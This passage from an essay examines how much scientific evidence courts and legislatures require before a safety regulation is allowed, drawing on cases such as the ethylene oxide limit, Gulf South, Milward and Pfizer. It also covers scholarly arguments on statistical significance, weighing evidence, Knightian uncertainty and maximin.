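The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit. Judge Carl McGowan accepted that the studies might individually fall short of textbook standards, but found their combined evidence "compelling". OSHA had acknowledged the flaws, answered the criticisms and treated the human studies as support for the animal ones. That was enough under substantial-evidence review, even if a reasonable person could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

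This reasoning is sound only if the studies have different weaknesses. Chemical contamination might explain the leukaemia at a Swedish factory, and a virus might explain the tumours in American rats, but neither could explain both. If every study had shared a flaw, such as poor records of what people had breathed, adding more would have repeated the error.

The D.C. Circuit also reviewed OSHA's reasons for dropping a second limit, which would have capped average exposure over 15 minutes at 10 ppm to control short bursts. OSHA had drafted this limit but dropped it after the White House budget office objected. The court found that the record did not support dropping it and sent the question back to the agency. An agency therefore has to explain a decision not to regulate as well as a decision to regulate, at least once it has taken up the question.

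### Rules that courts struck down

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools. People in insulated houses had complained of stinging eyes and trouble breathing. In a laboratory study, more than 100 of about 240 rats that breathed formaldehyde at roughly 14 ppm developed nasal cancer, and none of the unexposed rats did. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the average insulated home contained only about 0.12 ppm. The Commission used a mathematical model to estimate the risk at that lower level, and concluded that the insulation would cause cancer in up to 51 people in a million.

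In *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), a federal appeals court in New Orleans threw out the Commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation. The judges thought that one experiment on 240 rats could not support so precise an estimate of cancer risk. The Commission had also measured the air mostly in homes whose occupants had complained, so it did not know the formaldehyde levels in a typical insulated home. Nor had it estimated how many people would suffer stinging eyes at the levels found in houses. It had good evidence that formaldehyde was hazardous but poor evidence of how large the risk was in a house. International reviewers have classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen since 2004. When the judges in *Tyson* accepted several flawed studies of ethylene oxide, they distinguished *Gulf South* as a case of one study set against significant contrary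 evidence.

OSHA suffered a larger defeat over a rule that covered 428 substances. By 1988 it had issued only 24 standards for individual substances and calculated that reviewing the chemicals in use one by one would take decades. It therefore took the limits that an association of industrial hygienists recommended, gave the public 47 days to comment, and in January 1989 lowered 212 existing limits and set 164 new ones. It estimated that the rule as a whole would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year.

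In *American Federation of Labor v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit ruled for both the industry groups that thought OSHA's limits too strict and the unions that thought them too lax. Judge Peter Fay accepted that OSHA could deal with many substances in one proceeding, but held that each limit needed its own evidence and explanation. OSHA had generally summarised a few studies of a substance and then declared the risk significant, without estimating how many workers would fall ill. Its limit for bismuth telluride, a compound used in electronics, apparently rested on a single animal study that had found almost no effects at several times that concentration. For aluminium welding fumes, it cited no studies. Where it had set limits far below the levels that caused harm, it referred to safety factors without explaining how it had chosen them. OSHA conceded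 that its new limit for vinyl bromide would still leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, and said it had not gone lower for lack of time.

The total of 683 lives a year did not satisfy the Eleventh Circuit because it did not show which limits would save them. The average is fewer than two deaths a year for each limit that OSHA changed, but it would be the same if a dozen limits saved nearly everyone and the rest did nothing. The court wanted a rough estimate for each substance and a reason for choosing the number, not an exact probability or a particular kind of study. It set aside the whole rule, including the limits nobody had specifically attacked, and OSHA returned to its limits from 1971, most of which still apply. An agency that has to build a separate case for each of hundreds of hazards may end up regulating only a few of them.

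### Less proof for a test than for a ban

A regulator that cannot yet justify a restriction may be able to justify a demand for information. Congress built this idea into the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. EPA can restrict a chemical that "presents or will present an unreasonable risk". If the existing data are inadequate, it can also order manufacturers to test, at their own expense, a chemical that only "may present" such a risk.

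In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the D.C. Circuit considered EPA's order for tests of 2-ethylhexanoic acid, a liquid that industry consumes in making other chemicals. Studies suggested that it damaged the livers and foetuses of animals, and chemically similar substances caused cancer in animals. Only about 400 workers might touch it, and manufacturers produced a survey to show that these workers wore gloves. EPA criticised the survey's methods and argued that occasional spills would still reach the skin.

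The manufacturers claimed that EPA could not require testing until it showed that an unreasonable risk was more likely than not. Chief Judge Patricia Wald rejected this, mainly because it would have defeated the purpose of testing. A House committee had explained that if EPA could already establish the risk, it ought to regulate the chemical instead of studying it further. EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis" for suspecting that people came into contact with enough of the chemical to be harmed. It could infer contact from the way factories handled the chemical, without documenting any instance of it. But Congress had ruled out "mere conjecture or speculation", so EPA had to point to facts that raised the suspicion. Wald cited another court's description of the agency's task as producing substantial evidence of "doubt and uncertainty" rather than of fact.

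The lower threshold makes sense because a mistaken test order wastes money on experiments, while a mistaken ban can close a factory or remove a useful product. A test also produces evidence that the regulator needs for its next decision. Stevens made a similar suggestion in the *Benzene* case. If OSHA could justify a limit no stricter than 5 ppm, it could still require air monitoring and medical examinations for workers exposed to less, and tighten the limit if the results showed that it was too lenient. Such monitoring would also give a regulator the denominator that voluntary case reports lack.

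The table compares the thresholds that Congress set for different actions, as courts interpreted them.

| Action | Condition in the statute | What the agency has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Order tests of a chemical | It "may present an unreasonable risk" | A more-than-theoretical basis for suspicion |
| Restrict a chemical | It "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" | A reasonable basis, no stricter than more likely than not |
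| Control a fuel additive (1970 wording) | Its emissions "will endanger the public health" | A significant risk, weighed together with the severity of the harm |
| Limit a chemical at work | The limit is "reasonably necessary or appropriate" | That a significant risk is more likely than not |
| List an air pollutant for national limits (1970 wording) | It has "an adverse effect" on health | Actual harm |

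*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) concerns duties to disclose information, although advocates of regulating on case evidence often cite it. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose, and had heard from doctors and users that some people lost their sense of smell after using it. It forecast strong sales without telling investors about these reports. After a television programme reported the problem, Matrixx's shares fell by almost a quarter. Investors sued for securities fraud, and Matrixx argued that the reports could not have mattered to them because there were too few to be statistically significant.

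All nine justices rejected this defence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor observed that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that is not statistically significant, so a reasonable investor might care about it too. She gave the example of the FDA, which warned the company in 2009 that its Zicam products might be dangerous. The agency cited 130 reports of lost smell, the small number of such reports about other nasal cold remedies, and research showing that zinc salts can damage the sense of smell. But Sotomayor added that reports alone would not usually be enough, and that their source, content and context mattered. The Court was deciding what a company must tell its shareholders, at an early stage of the case, when judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. It did not decide whether Zicam caused the injuries, or how much evidence an agency needs for a ban.

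### Agency findings since 2021

*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) made it harder to attack a rule just because the agency commissioned no study. The Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its restrictions on owning several newspapers and broadcasters in one area, after concluding that this was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. An appeals court found the data inadequate. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, because the Commission had asked the public for better data, received little, and made a reasonable prediction from what it had. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the general law on agency procedure does not require agencies to conduct or commission empirical or statistical studies. Congress can still require such studies in a particular statute. The decision helps agencies that want to loosen rules on limited evidence as much as those that want to tighten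 them.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, including how much evidence it requires. The Court said that review of an agency's factual findings remains deferential, so a judge who doubts EPA's reading of a rat study still asks only whether it was reasonable. In *Chemical Manufacturers*, the D.C. Circuit found that Congress had not settled how probable a risk must be before EPA can order tests, and upheld the agency's answer as reasonable. A court facing that question for the first time today would have to find the best answer itself. *Loper Bright* left such earlier decisions in force as precedents, but a regulator working under a new statute can no longer count on courts to defer to its view of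 how much proof the statute requires.

In May 2025 President Trump tried to raise the standard from inside the government with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It tells agencies to rely on research that is reproducible, transparent about its errors and uncertainties, falsifiable and subject to unbiased peer review. Agencies must also publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows. The order sets no significance threshold, and it tells agencies to judge the weight of the evidence, considering the quality and relevance of each piece. But it restricts their use of "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" to cases where the law requires such assumptions or they are otherwise pertinent.

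One of the order's examples concerns the lobster fishery off New England, whose ropes can entangle North Atlantic right whales. The federal fisheries service had resolved uncertainty in the whales' favour by using worst-case assumptions. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in 2023 because the Endangered Species Act directs the agency to determine what is likely. In 1976 the same court had accepted a precautionary approach because the Clean Air Act used the word "endanger", so the outcome again depended largely on the statute's wording.

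An executive order cannot change a statute, and this one gives private parties no right to enforce it in court. It does not prevent an agency from relying on several inconclusive studies if the agency is candid about their weaknesses, as OSHA was with ethylene oxide. Its practical effect depends on the officials who apply it. They could use it to improve the explanations that courts already require, or to hold back rules whose evidence is unlikely ever to meet the order's ideal, such as rules on rare or slow-developing harms that researchers cannot reproduce in an experiment.

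### Laws passed by legislatures

A legislature that writes a safety rule into a statute needs far less evidence than an agency does, because it doesn't have to compile a record or answer comments. Unless the law affects a fundamental right or singles out a group by a trait such as race, judges apply rational-basis review and uphold it if any conceivable set of facts could make it reasonable. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), a case about cable television franchising, the Supreme Court said that a legislative choice "may be based on rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A state could therefore ban a chemical on evidence too weak to defend an OSHA limit in court, if federal law allowed the ban.

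Courts presume that laws restricting speech because of its content are invalid. In 2005 California banned the sale of violent video games to children and defended the law with psychological studies. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, applied strict scrutiny, under which the state has to identify an actual problem and show that restricting speech is necessary to solve it. California had argued that legislators could make a predictive judgement from competing studies. Scalia replied that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

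He found that the studies mostly showed correlation and that any effects were small. In one, people who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete the word "explo_e" with a "d" than with an "r". California's own expert had testified that the effects were about the same size as those of violence on television, yet the state had not restricted television or cartoons. A significant p-value would not have answered these objections, which concerned whether the effect was causal, how large it was, and whether the law addressed it consistently. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, listed scores of studies and thought that judges should defer to the legislature because they lack the training to settle such a dispute. The majority's approach could also govern laws that restrict what an AI system may write, if courts treat its output as protected speech.

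### Precaution in European law

EU courts apply a general precautionary principle, which the treaties set out for environmental policy and the courts have extended to health. The leading case on its limits is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). In December 1998 the EU's governments withdrew approval for virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. They feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. This could make a closely related drug less effective, which doctors hoped to use against infections that resisted other treatment. Nobody had shown that this had harmed a patient, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had concluded that the use of virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health.

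Pfizer, which made the drug, asked the EU's Court of First Instance to annul the ban and lost. The court held that public authorities may act before science has fully shown that a risk is real or how serious it is, but may not base a measure on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning conjecture without scientific support. The available data must adequately support the existence of the risk, and independent experts must assess it as thoroughly as circumstances allow. Authorities also may not aim for zero risk, since nobody can prove that a product is completely harmless.

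This minimum is close to the American ones. A "purely hypothetical" suspicion about virginiamycin would also have failed as a hunch under *Ethyl* or as a merely theoretical concern under *Chemical Manufacturers*. The two systems differ more above the minimum. The European principle covers health risks in general, while an American agency's freedom to take precautions depends on its statute. OSHA must show that a significant risk is more likely than not, even for a chemical that EPA can regulate in outdoor air without showing this.

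The Court of First Instance also held that the EU's governments could reject the committee's conclusion, because they were politically responsible for the decision and the committee was not. But they had to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the opinion they rejected. The judges found that the governments had met this standard by relying on parts of the committee's own analysis, reports from other international and national bodies, and new research into how resistance spreads. The EU later banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters from January 2006.

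## Why do many legal scholars reject significance as the test for a rule?

Courts let regulators act without a statistically significant result mainly because legislatures have not required one. A legislature could start requiring one, so it matters whether significance would be a good test for a safety rule. Many legal scholars think it would be a bad test, though some of their arguments prove less than the scholars think.

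### The cost of each mistake

In *The Normative Nature of Risk Assessment* (1997), the philosopher Carl Cranor argues that since every procedure for identifying dangerous chemicals makes mistakes, regulators should choose the one whose mistakes cost society least. He would minimise

(N<sub>FN</sub> × C<sub>FN</sub>) + (N<sub>FP</sub> × C<sub>FP</sub>) + C<sub>T</sub>

where N<sub>FN</sub> and N<sub>FP</sub> are the numbers of false negatives and false positives, C<sub>FN</sub> and C<sub>FP</sub> are what each costs in money, suffering and lost opportunities, and C<sub>T</sub> is the cost of the testing.

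Institutions already weigh false positives against false negatives differently. Doctors who screen for breast cancer tolerate many false positives, because a second test can correct them, while a missed tumour can kill. Criminal courts would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Scientists who insist on the 5% level are closer to the criminal courts, because they accept missing some real effects to keep false findings out of the knowledge that later research builds on. Cranor argues that a regulator who borrows their convention has decided which mistake is worse, often without noticing.

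In the example of the 500 workers, the threshold for significance is ten cases. If the regulator acts only on ten or more, a harmless chemical has a 3% chance of triggering a rule, and a chemical that doubles the rate of illness has a 46% chance of going unregulated. If the regulator acts on eight or more, those chances become 13% and 22%. The table applies both thresholds to 100 chemicals.

| Chemicals that double the rate | Missed dangers, acting on ten cases | Missed dangers, acting on eight | False alarms, acting on ten cases | False alarms, acting on eight |
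|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 12.0 |
| 50 of 100 | 22.9 | 11.0 | 1.6 | 6.7 |

When ten of the chemicals are dangerous, the lower threshold catches about two more of them and causes nine more false alarms. It is worth adopting only if a missed danger harms society at least about four times as much as a false alarm. When fifty are dangerous, it is worth adopting even if a missed danger does only half as much harm as a false alarm.

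Cranor's argument shows that the 5% level is not neutral, but not that a looser threshold is always better. False alarms can lead to deaths too, as in Cranor's example of a slow safety review that keeps an effective AIDS drug from patients. His formula also needs at least a rough estimate of how many suspected dangers are real. Without one, some scholars use breakeven analysis, which calculates how likely a harm would have to be to justify a rule, or maximin, which compares only the worst outcomes.

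The last term in the formula, the cost of testing, is large. Cranor reports that estimating the potency of one carcinogen took between half a person-year and five person-years, while the EPA's inventory listed 72,000 chemicals. Even at half a person-year each, assessing them all would take 36,000 person-years, and people would remain exposed in the meantime. He would therefore require less evidence for a warning than for a limit on how much of a substance the air may contain.

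This argument is about when to act, and it should not affect how strong a regulator says the evidence is. David Schwartz, a scientific consultant, made this objection in *Policy and the Transparency of Values in Science* (2014). He accepted that protecting the public may justify a lower standard, but pointed out that an anecdote is weak evidence whoever relies on it. Elliott and Resnik (2014), whose article prompted his letter, agreed that the evidence stays the same, but added that people still have to interpret and weigh it, and that many policy disputes are about how to do so. Both sides wanted officials to be open about their standards. A regulator who thinks there is a 20% chance that a chemical is deadly may have good reason to restrict it, but should not describe the danger as established.

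### Does the law ask for less certainty than science?

Opponents of the significance test often say that scientists demand 95% certainty while civil courts require only a little over 50%. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, a 2021 commentary on compensation for climate damage, makes this mistaken comparison, as the D.C. Circuit did in the lead case.

Barnes clears up the confusion by separating three probabilities. Suppose a doctor's late diagnosis cut a patient's chance of recovery from 30% to 10%. Barnes calls the 20-point loss a fact probability, a number that is part of the claim. The belief probability is how confident the jury is that the claim is true. If the jurors are only 40% sure of the 20-point figure, the patient has not met the burden of proof. The p-value, which Barnes calls the sampling error probability, is neither of these. Barnes compares a bare statistic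 to a man on a railway platform who announces an 85% chance that rush-hour crowds delayed the train, because listeners can't tell from the figure whether he knows anything about trains.

Neither side in a dispute can therefore convert a p-value into a degree of certainty, and Cranor's argument for acting on evidence that falls short of statistical significance does not depend on doing so.

Judges have also turned the size of an effect into a legal threshold. In *Guarding the Gate to the Courthouse* (1999), the law professor Lucinda Finley describes how federal trial judges began to reject expert testimony that a product had caused an illness unless studies of human populations showed that it at least doubled the risk. If exposure exactly doubles the rate of an illness, half of the cases among exposed people would have happened anyway, so the product is more likely than not to have caused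 any one patient's illness only if it more than doubles the rate.

The rule grew out of lawsuits over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The judges in those cases had good evidence against the plaintiffs, because numerous studies had found that the drug did not appreciably increase birth defects. Finley objects that judges then applied the rule far more widely, which left injured people to bear the consequences of scientific uncertainty even when a manufacturer had done little research on its product. Her objection is strongest where nobody has run an adequate study, because the failure to show a doubled risk is then no evidence that the product is safe.

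The doubling rule is irrelevant to most regulation, whatever its merits in a lawsuit. Eight illnesses among 500 workers, when five were expected, is an increase of 60%. If the increase is real, no single worker could show that the chemical probably caused their illness, but a rule would still prevent three illnesses.

### The science charade

Studies cannot settle some of the questions that a rule raises, whether or not their results are significant. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the word "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995), the law professor Wendy Wagner gives the example of formaldehyde. Experiments can show how many nasal tumours high doses cause in laboratory mice, but not what low doses do to people. To set a limit, regulators have to decide what risk is acceptable, such as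 one illness in a million people, and then choose an assumption for estimating the risk to people from the results in mice.

Wagner objects that agencies present these choices as scientific findings. She calls this the science charade, which she defines as exaggerating the contribution of science to avoid accountability for policy decisions. Some officials do it unintentionally and others deliberately. They have good reasons to, since many statutes require them to base limits on science, and a technical justification makes a decision harder for politicians, interest groups and judges to challenge. As a result, the public has little say in the value judgements, and specialists spend years arguing over data that could never settle the matter.

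She calculates that by 1987 agencies had issued less than 15% of the necessary standards under laws that required them to determine a safe level scientifically. Laws that required the best available pollution controls produced about three times as many standards over the same length of time. These figures show that science-based limits are slow, but not that the charade is the reason, because lawsuits, small budgets and the difficulty of the work would slow them too.

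Her account of the incentives is more convincing. In the benzene dispute, for example, OSHA's estimate of the risk was nearly 200 times the industry's, yet both looked like scientific results.

A statute that made statistical significance the test for a rule would probably make the charade worse. Officials would still have to choose which doses to test, which illnesses to count and how to extrapolate from animals to people, but the debate would be about a p-value instead. Wagner proposes that agencies state where the science ends and policy begins, and that courts check that they do so accurately. This would not make rules stricter. If an agency admitted that it had assumed there was no safe dose, Congress could tell it to assume something else.

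### Five lines of evidence in *Milward*

Scholars who reject significance usually want regulators and courts to weigh all the evidence together instead of discarding each study that is inconclusive alone. Sheldon Krimsky, who studied science policy, defined this "weight of evidence" approach in 2005 as a process that takes into account all the scientific evidence relevant to a causal hypothesis. McGarity and Shapiro (2013) proposed a single weight-of-the-evidence approach for agencies and for courts hearing injury claims in *Regulatory Science in Rulemaking and Tort*. Their article appeared in a journal issue about *Milward*, the lawsuit that has become the main test of the idea.

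Brian Milward, a refrigeration technician, worked with products that contained benzene for about 30 years. In 2004 doctors found that he had acute promyelocytic leukaemia (APL), a rare form of a commoner cancer, acute myeloid leukaemia (AML). He sued the companies that made and supplied the products. To reach a jury he first had to show that benzene can cause APL at all, and his expert on that question was Martyn Smith, a toxicologist at Berkeley. Smith relied on five lines of evidence:

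1. Benzene causes AML, as studies of workers had shown with statistical significance.
2. All forms of AML, including APL, probably begin in the same kind of damaged stem cell.
3. The substances that benzene turns into in the body damage chromosomes in bone marrow.
4. Those substances block an enzyme that keeps chromosomes intact, and some cancer drugs that block the same enzyme cause APL.
5. A few studies had found somewhat more APL than expected among workers exposed to benzene, though not significantly more.

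The trial judge, George O'Toole, refused to let a jury hear this opinion. Every form of AML has its own chromosome changes, and nobody had published evidence that benzene caused the rearrangement found in APL. O'Toole compared Smith's reasoning to arguing that a bull in a china shop that has smashed the teacups must also smash the crystal, even though the crystal might be locked away.

The First Circuit reversed O'Toole in *Milward v. Acuity Specialty Products Group, Inc.* (2011). Chief Judge Sandra Lynch held that he had treated the evidence "atomistically", rejecting each line of evidence because it did not prove causation on its own, though Smith had never said that it did. She also held that O'Toole was wrong to treat the lack of statistical significance as a crucial flaw, given how rare the disease is. Smith estimated that a conclusive study would need hundreds of thousands of highly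 exposed workers.

That estimate is about right. At the rates the court gave, APL affects roughly two to three and a half people in a million each year. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a study would need about ten expected cases, which means following some 300,000 to 600,000 workers for ten years. With a disease this rare, the lack of a significant result is no evidence that benzene is harmless. Cranor, who testified for Milward about scientific method, later wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, that courts had wrongly treated studies finding no effect as definitive proof that there was none.

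But the five lines are weaker together than their number suggests. Separate studies with different flaws can support each other, as they did when OSHA regulated ethylene oxide. Smith's first two lines instead form a chain, because the first is relevant only if the second is true. If a juror thinks each of two links is 80% likely, the chain is only 64% likely. The third and fourth lines also depend on APL behaving like other leukaemias, or benzene behaving like the cancer drugs. The First Circuit had to soften its description of the third line. Its opinion had said that benzene causes the chromosomal damage characteristic of APL, which was the point in dispute, but its *Errata Sheet* changed this to "the general types of cellular damage" known to cause the disease.

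The fifth line was the only direct evidence from people, and it has drawn the harshest criticism. Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who writes the blog Tortini, examined it in *Reference Manual's Chapter on Expert Witness Testimony Admissibility* (2026). Smith had recalculated the result of a 1982 study after leaving out some patients, and got an odds ratio of 1.51, where 1 means no association, with a p-value of 0.72. The data were compatible with anything from an 85% reduction in the odds to a fifteenfold increase. Without his changes the ratio was 0.71, an association in the opposite direction. The First Circuit left such disputes over calculation to the jury. Smith replied that if benzene did not cause APL, studies might have found no cases among exposed workers. But people who never handle benzene also develop APL, so a few cases among workers are unsurprising.

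*Milward* decided only that a jury could hear Smith's opinion, and no jury ever ruled on it. Milward still had to prove that benzene had caused his own illness. In 2016, in *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corp*, he lost because he had no admissible expert testimony on that point. LexBlog reports that his expert had not explained why she chose her studies, and that she could rule out an unknown cause only by assuming that benzene was responsible.

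### Is weighing evidence a method?

Cranor described Smith's reasoning in court as inference to the best explanation. A scientist notices an association, lists and ranks the possible explanations, looks for evidence that distinguishes between them, considers everything relevant and uses professional judgement to pick the best. On Tortini, Schachtman objects that this method gives a scientist no point at which to conclude that the evidence is inadequate, even though the best available explanation may be a poor one. He adds that Smith and the First Circuit misused Austin Bradford Hill's list, which Hill meant for associations that chance could not easily explain. He wants experts to decide in advance which studies they will count and how much weight each kind deserves.

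Schachtman opposes *Milward*, but he has a fair complaint about its defenders. In *Vectors, Stressors, and Cranors* (2013) he pointed out that the journal issue about the case contained no critical articles, and that the Center for Progressive Reform had helped organise the symposium it came from. Krimsky, who favoured weighing the evidence, conceded that people who claim to do it rarely explain their method.

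Other defence lawyers make the same objection more bluntly in *Challenging Weight of the Evidence Methodology* (In-House Defense Quarterly, 2017), which compares the approach to "Because I say so". It cites *Magistrini*, in which a federal judge excluded an expert who had linked a dry-cleaning chemical to leukaemia without explaining how he weighed the contrary studies. A Pennsylvania court went further in 2013, holding that weight of the evidence is not a scientific methodology because nobody can verify or replicate a subjective judgement.

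The same article accepts that the approach may be appropriate for government regulation, since regulators warn of possible hazards while courts assign blame. Ten years after the D.C. Circuit upheld OSHA's limit on ethylene oxide, another federal appeals court, in *Allen v. Pennsylvania Engineering*, excluded testimony from experts who had weighed the evidence in a similar way to blame the gas for one worker's brain cancer. The court said that agencies may reasonably act on less proof. The two cases concerned different cancers, and studies of thousands of workers had found no link between the gas and brain cancer. The article's concession does not cover every agency, because OSHA has to show that a significant risk is more likely than not.

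In *Making Method Visible*, Pascual, Wagner and Fisher (2013) respond to the charge that weighing evidence has no method. They argue that scientists have several legitimate methods of inference, including the p-value, and that an agency should state which it used and why it suits the data. Courts would then ask whether the agency has identified its methods and explained how they fit the information and support its conclusions.

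Their main example is Vioxx, a painkiller that an FDA scientist estimated had caused about 55,000 deaths. They blame the FDA's reliance on p-values from clinical trials. Merck, the manufacturer, had kept the trial groups alike by leaving out older patients with heart disease, who were later shown to be at greatest risk. The example is less clear-cut than they suggest, because Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a randomised trial found a significant increase in heart attacks and strokes. The significance test detected the harm once the trial was long enough. But the earlier trials were a poor guide to the drug's effects on the people who would take it, and p-values don't measure how well a trial represents those people.

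A dispute over pesticides supports these scholars better. The Fish and Wildlife Service must give endangered species the benefit of the doubt, so it uses the sound parts of a flawed study if they suggest danger, and makes generous assumptions about how far a spray drifts. The EPA must balance a pesticide's benefits against its harms, so it excludes unreliable studies and assumes ordinary drift. The agencies read the same research and reached opposite conclusions, which looked like a scientific disagreement until somebody compared their assumptions.

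An agency can answer the complaint that weighing evidence is mere assertion by listing the studies it counted and explaining the weight it gave them. A critic can then repeat the steps and find the weak one, which is what the judge in *Magistrini* wanted. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that EPA's draft on formaldehyde, about 1,000 pages long, contained little about its methods beyond a brief introductory chapter. The panel asked for the search strategies and the criteria for including studies.

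But openness doesn't show which method is right. The two pesticide assessments would still conflict even if both agencies fully explained their reasoning. Openness also doesn't stop an agency from choosing its method after seeing which one gives the answer it wants. Schachtman's demand for rules fixed in advance would help prevent that, and an agency could meet it without adopting a significance threshold.

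Pascual and colleagues admit that visible methods are no "magic wand". They also note that courts sometimes defer to an agency's technical findings but closely scrutinise the choices it admits to making, which gives officials a reason not to disclose them. However, OSHA's candour about its ethylene oxide studies did not hurt it in court.

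## How can a rule be justified when nobody can put a probability on the harm?

OSHA and the benzene industry disagreed widely about how many workers benzene would kill, but both based their estimates on people who had already developed leukaemia. Some feared harms have never happened, and specialists have no agreed way to estimate their likelihood. A regulator can't justify a rule against such a harm in the usual way, by multiplying its likelihood by its size. Legal scholars and economists have proposed other justifications, though each still requires some estimate.

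### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein applies the distinction to government in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). Under Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but, unlike with risk, have no basis for giving each one a probability. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar contrast between roulette and the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time.

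Many cases fall between the two. Sunstein calls uncertainty bounded when specialists agree that the chance of a disaster is between 1% and 5% but can't be more precise. He thinks most regulatory problems involve no more uncertainty than that. He is less confident about AI, and asks on what basis anyone could decide whether the chance that it will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

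Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Someone who flies instead of driving has implicitly judged the odds of a crash. Sunstein replies that an economist could also calculate probabilities from the choices his Labradors make about cars and strangers. Those probabilities would describe the dogs' beliefs, but a regulator needs to know how dangerous the cars are.

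Another way around the problem is to treat every possible outcome as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary. The chance of catastrophe then depends on how the outcomes are listed. It is 50% if the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 33% if the list is "catastrophe", "minor harm" and "no harm", even though the evidence is the same.

### Paying to keep an option open

A regulator who doesn't know the odds may prefer to wait. Circular A-4, the White House's 2003 guidance on analysing regulations, let agencies delay a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay has costs too. Waiting is most attractive when one of the choices is permanent. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, a 2006 law review article, Sunstein argued that regulators uncertain about an irreversible loss should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. Economists use the term "option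 value" for the most that this flexibility is worth.

Suppose a company wants to release a modified insect that eats crop pests, and nobody could recall the insects afterwards. There is a 90% chance that they are harmless and would bring $1 billion in benefits, and a 10% chance that they would do $4 billion of damage. Releasing them now is worth $500 million on average. A year's field study would show whether they are harmful, and the regulator could then allow the release only if they are harmless, which is worth $900 million on average. The option to wait is worth the $400 million difference, so the regulator should wait even if a year's delay would cost $100 million in lost harvests.

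The calculation depends on the 10% figure. Without it, we can say only that waiting is worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds 2.5%, so the regulator must at least believe that it does. The argument also assumes that the study will settle the question. If the regulator learns nothing from it, they face the same choice a year later and have lost the $100 million. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example if people go hungry while the study runs.

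Sunstein also proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes three versions. In the mildest, regulators should consider even very unlikely catastrophes. In a stronger version, they should pay for a margin of safety, as a household buys insurance even though the premium exceeds its average loss, and the size of the margin should depend on its cost. In the strictest, they should identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

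These versions are narrower than a general duty of precaution, which Sunstein (2014), in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, considers self-defeating because rules that reduce some risks create others. European courts avoid part of this difficulty by requiring scientific support for the risk, but neither that requirement nor the insurance version settles how much a government should spend on safety. A household can compare premiums with records of fires and burglaries, while a regulator insuring against an unprecedented event has to guess what a fair premium would be.

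### Choosing the least bad worst case

The strictest version applies maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In one you either receive $100 or are shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If nobody can tell you the odds, the second gamble looks much wiser.

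Gardiner took his conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, who had defended maximin as a way of choosing principles of justice. The conditions are that there are no reliable probabilities, that people can hardly accept the worst outcome, and that they care little about the gains they would give up by playing safe. The last condition is the hardest to meet in public policy. The table shows two technologies, a pesticide and a reactor, that a regulator could allow or ban. The pesticide's figures follow an example of Sunstein's, and I invented the reactor's.

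| Decision | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a new pesticide | Gain of $2 billion | Loss of $10 million |
| Allow a new type of reactor | Gain of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |
| Ban either one | 0 | 0 |

Maximin bans both. Banning the pesticide would mean giving up a possible $2 billion to avoid a possible loss of $10 million, which society could easily bear. Because the rule compares only worst cases, it can forbid anything with a terrible one, however large the benefits. A ban may have a terrible worst case too. If the reactor were the only way to avoid a ruinous energy shortage, maximin would require comparing the shortage with the accident.

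Gardiner tries to limit the rule to realistic threats. But as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has assigned it a probability, at least roughly. The examples chosen by defenders of maximin also show that such judgements can become outdated. Gardiner applied the rule to genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power in 1983, when he thought that sun, wind and water could be no more than side options. Sunstein finds both examples badly out of date.

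Another problem with maximin is its cost. Suppose a country faces a thousand potential catastrophes of unknown likelihood and a thousand very serious hazards of known likelihood, some as high as 90%. Under maximin, it would spend heavily on each potential catastrophe and might run out of money before dealing with any of the hazards it knew were very likely.

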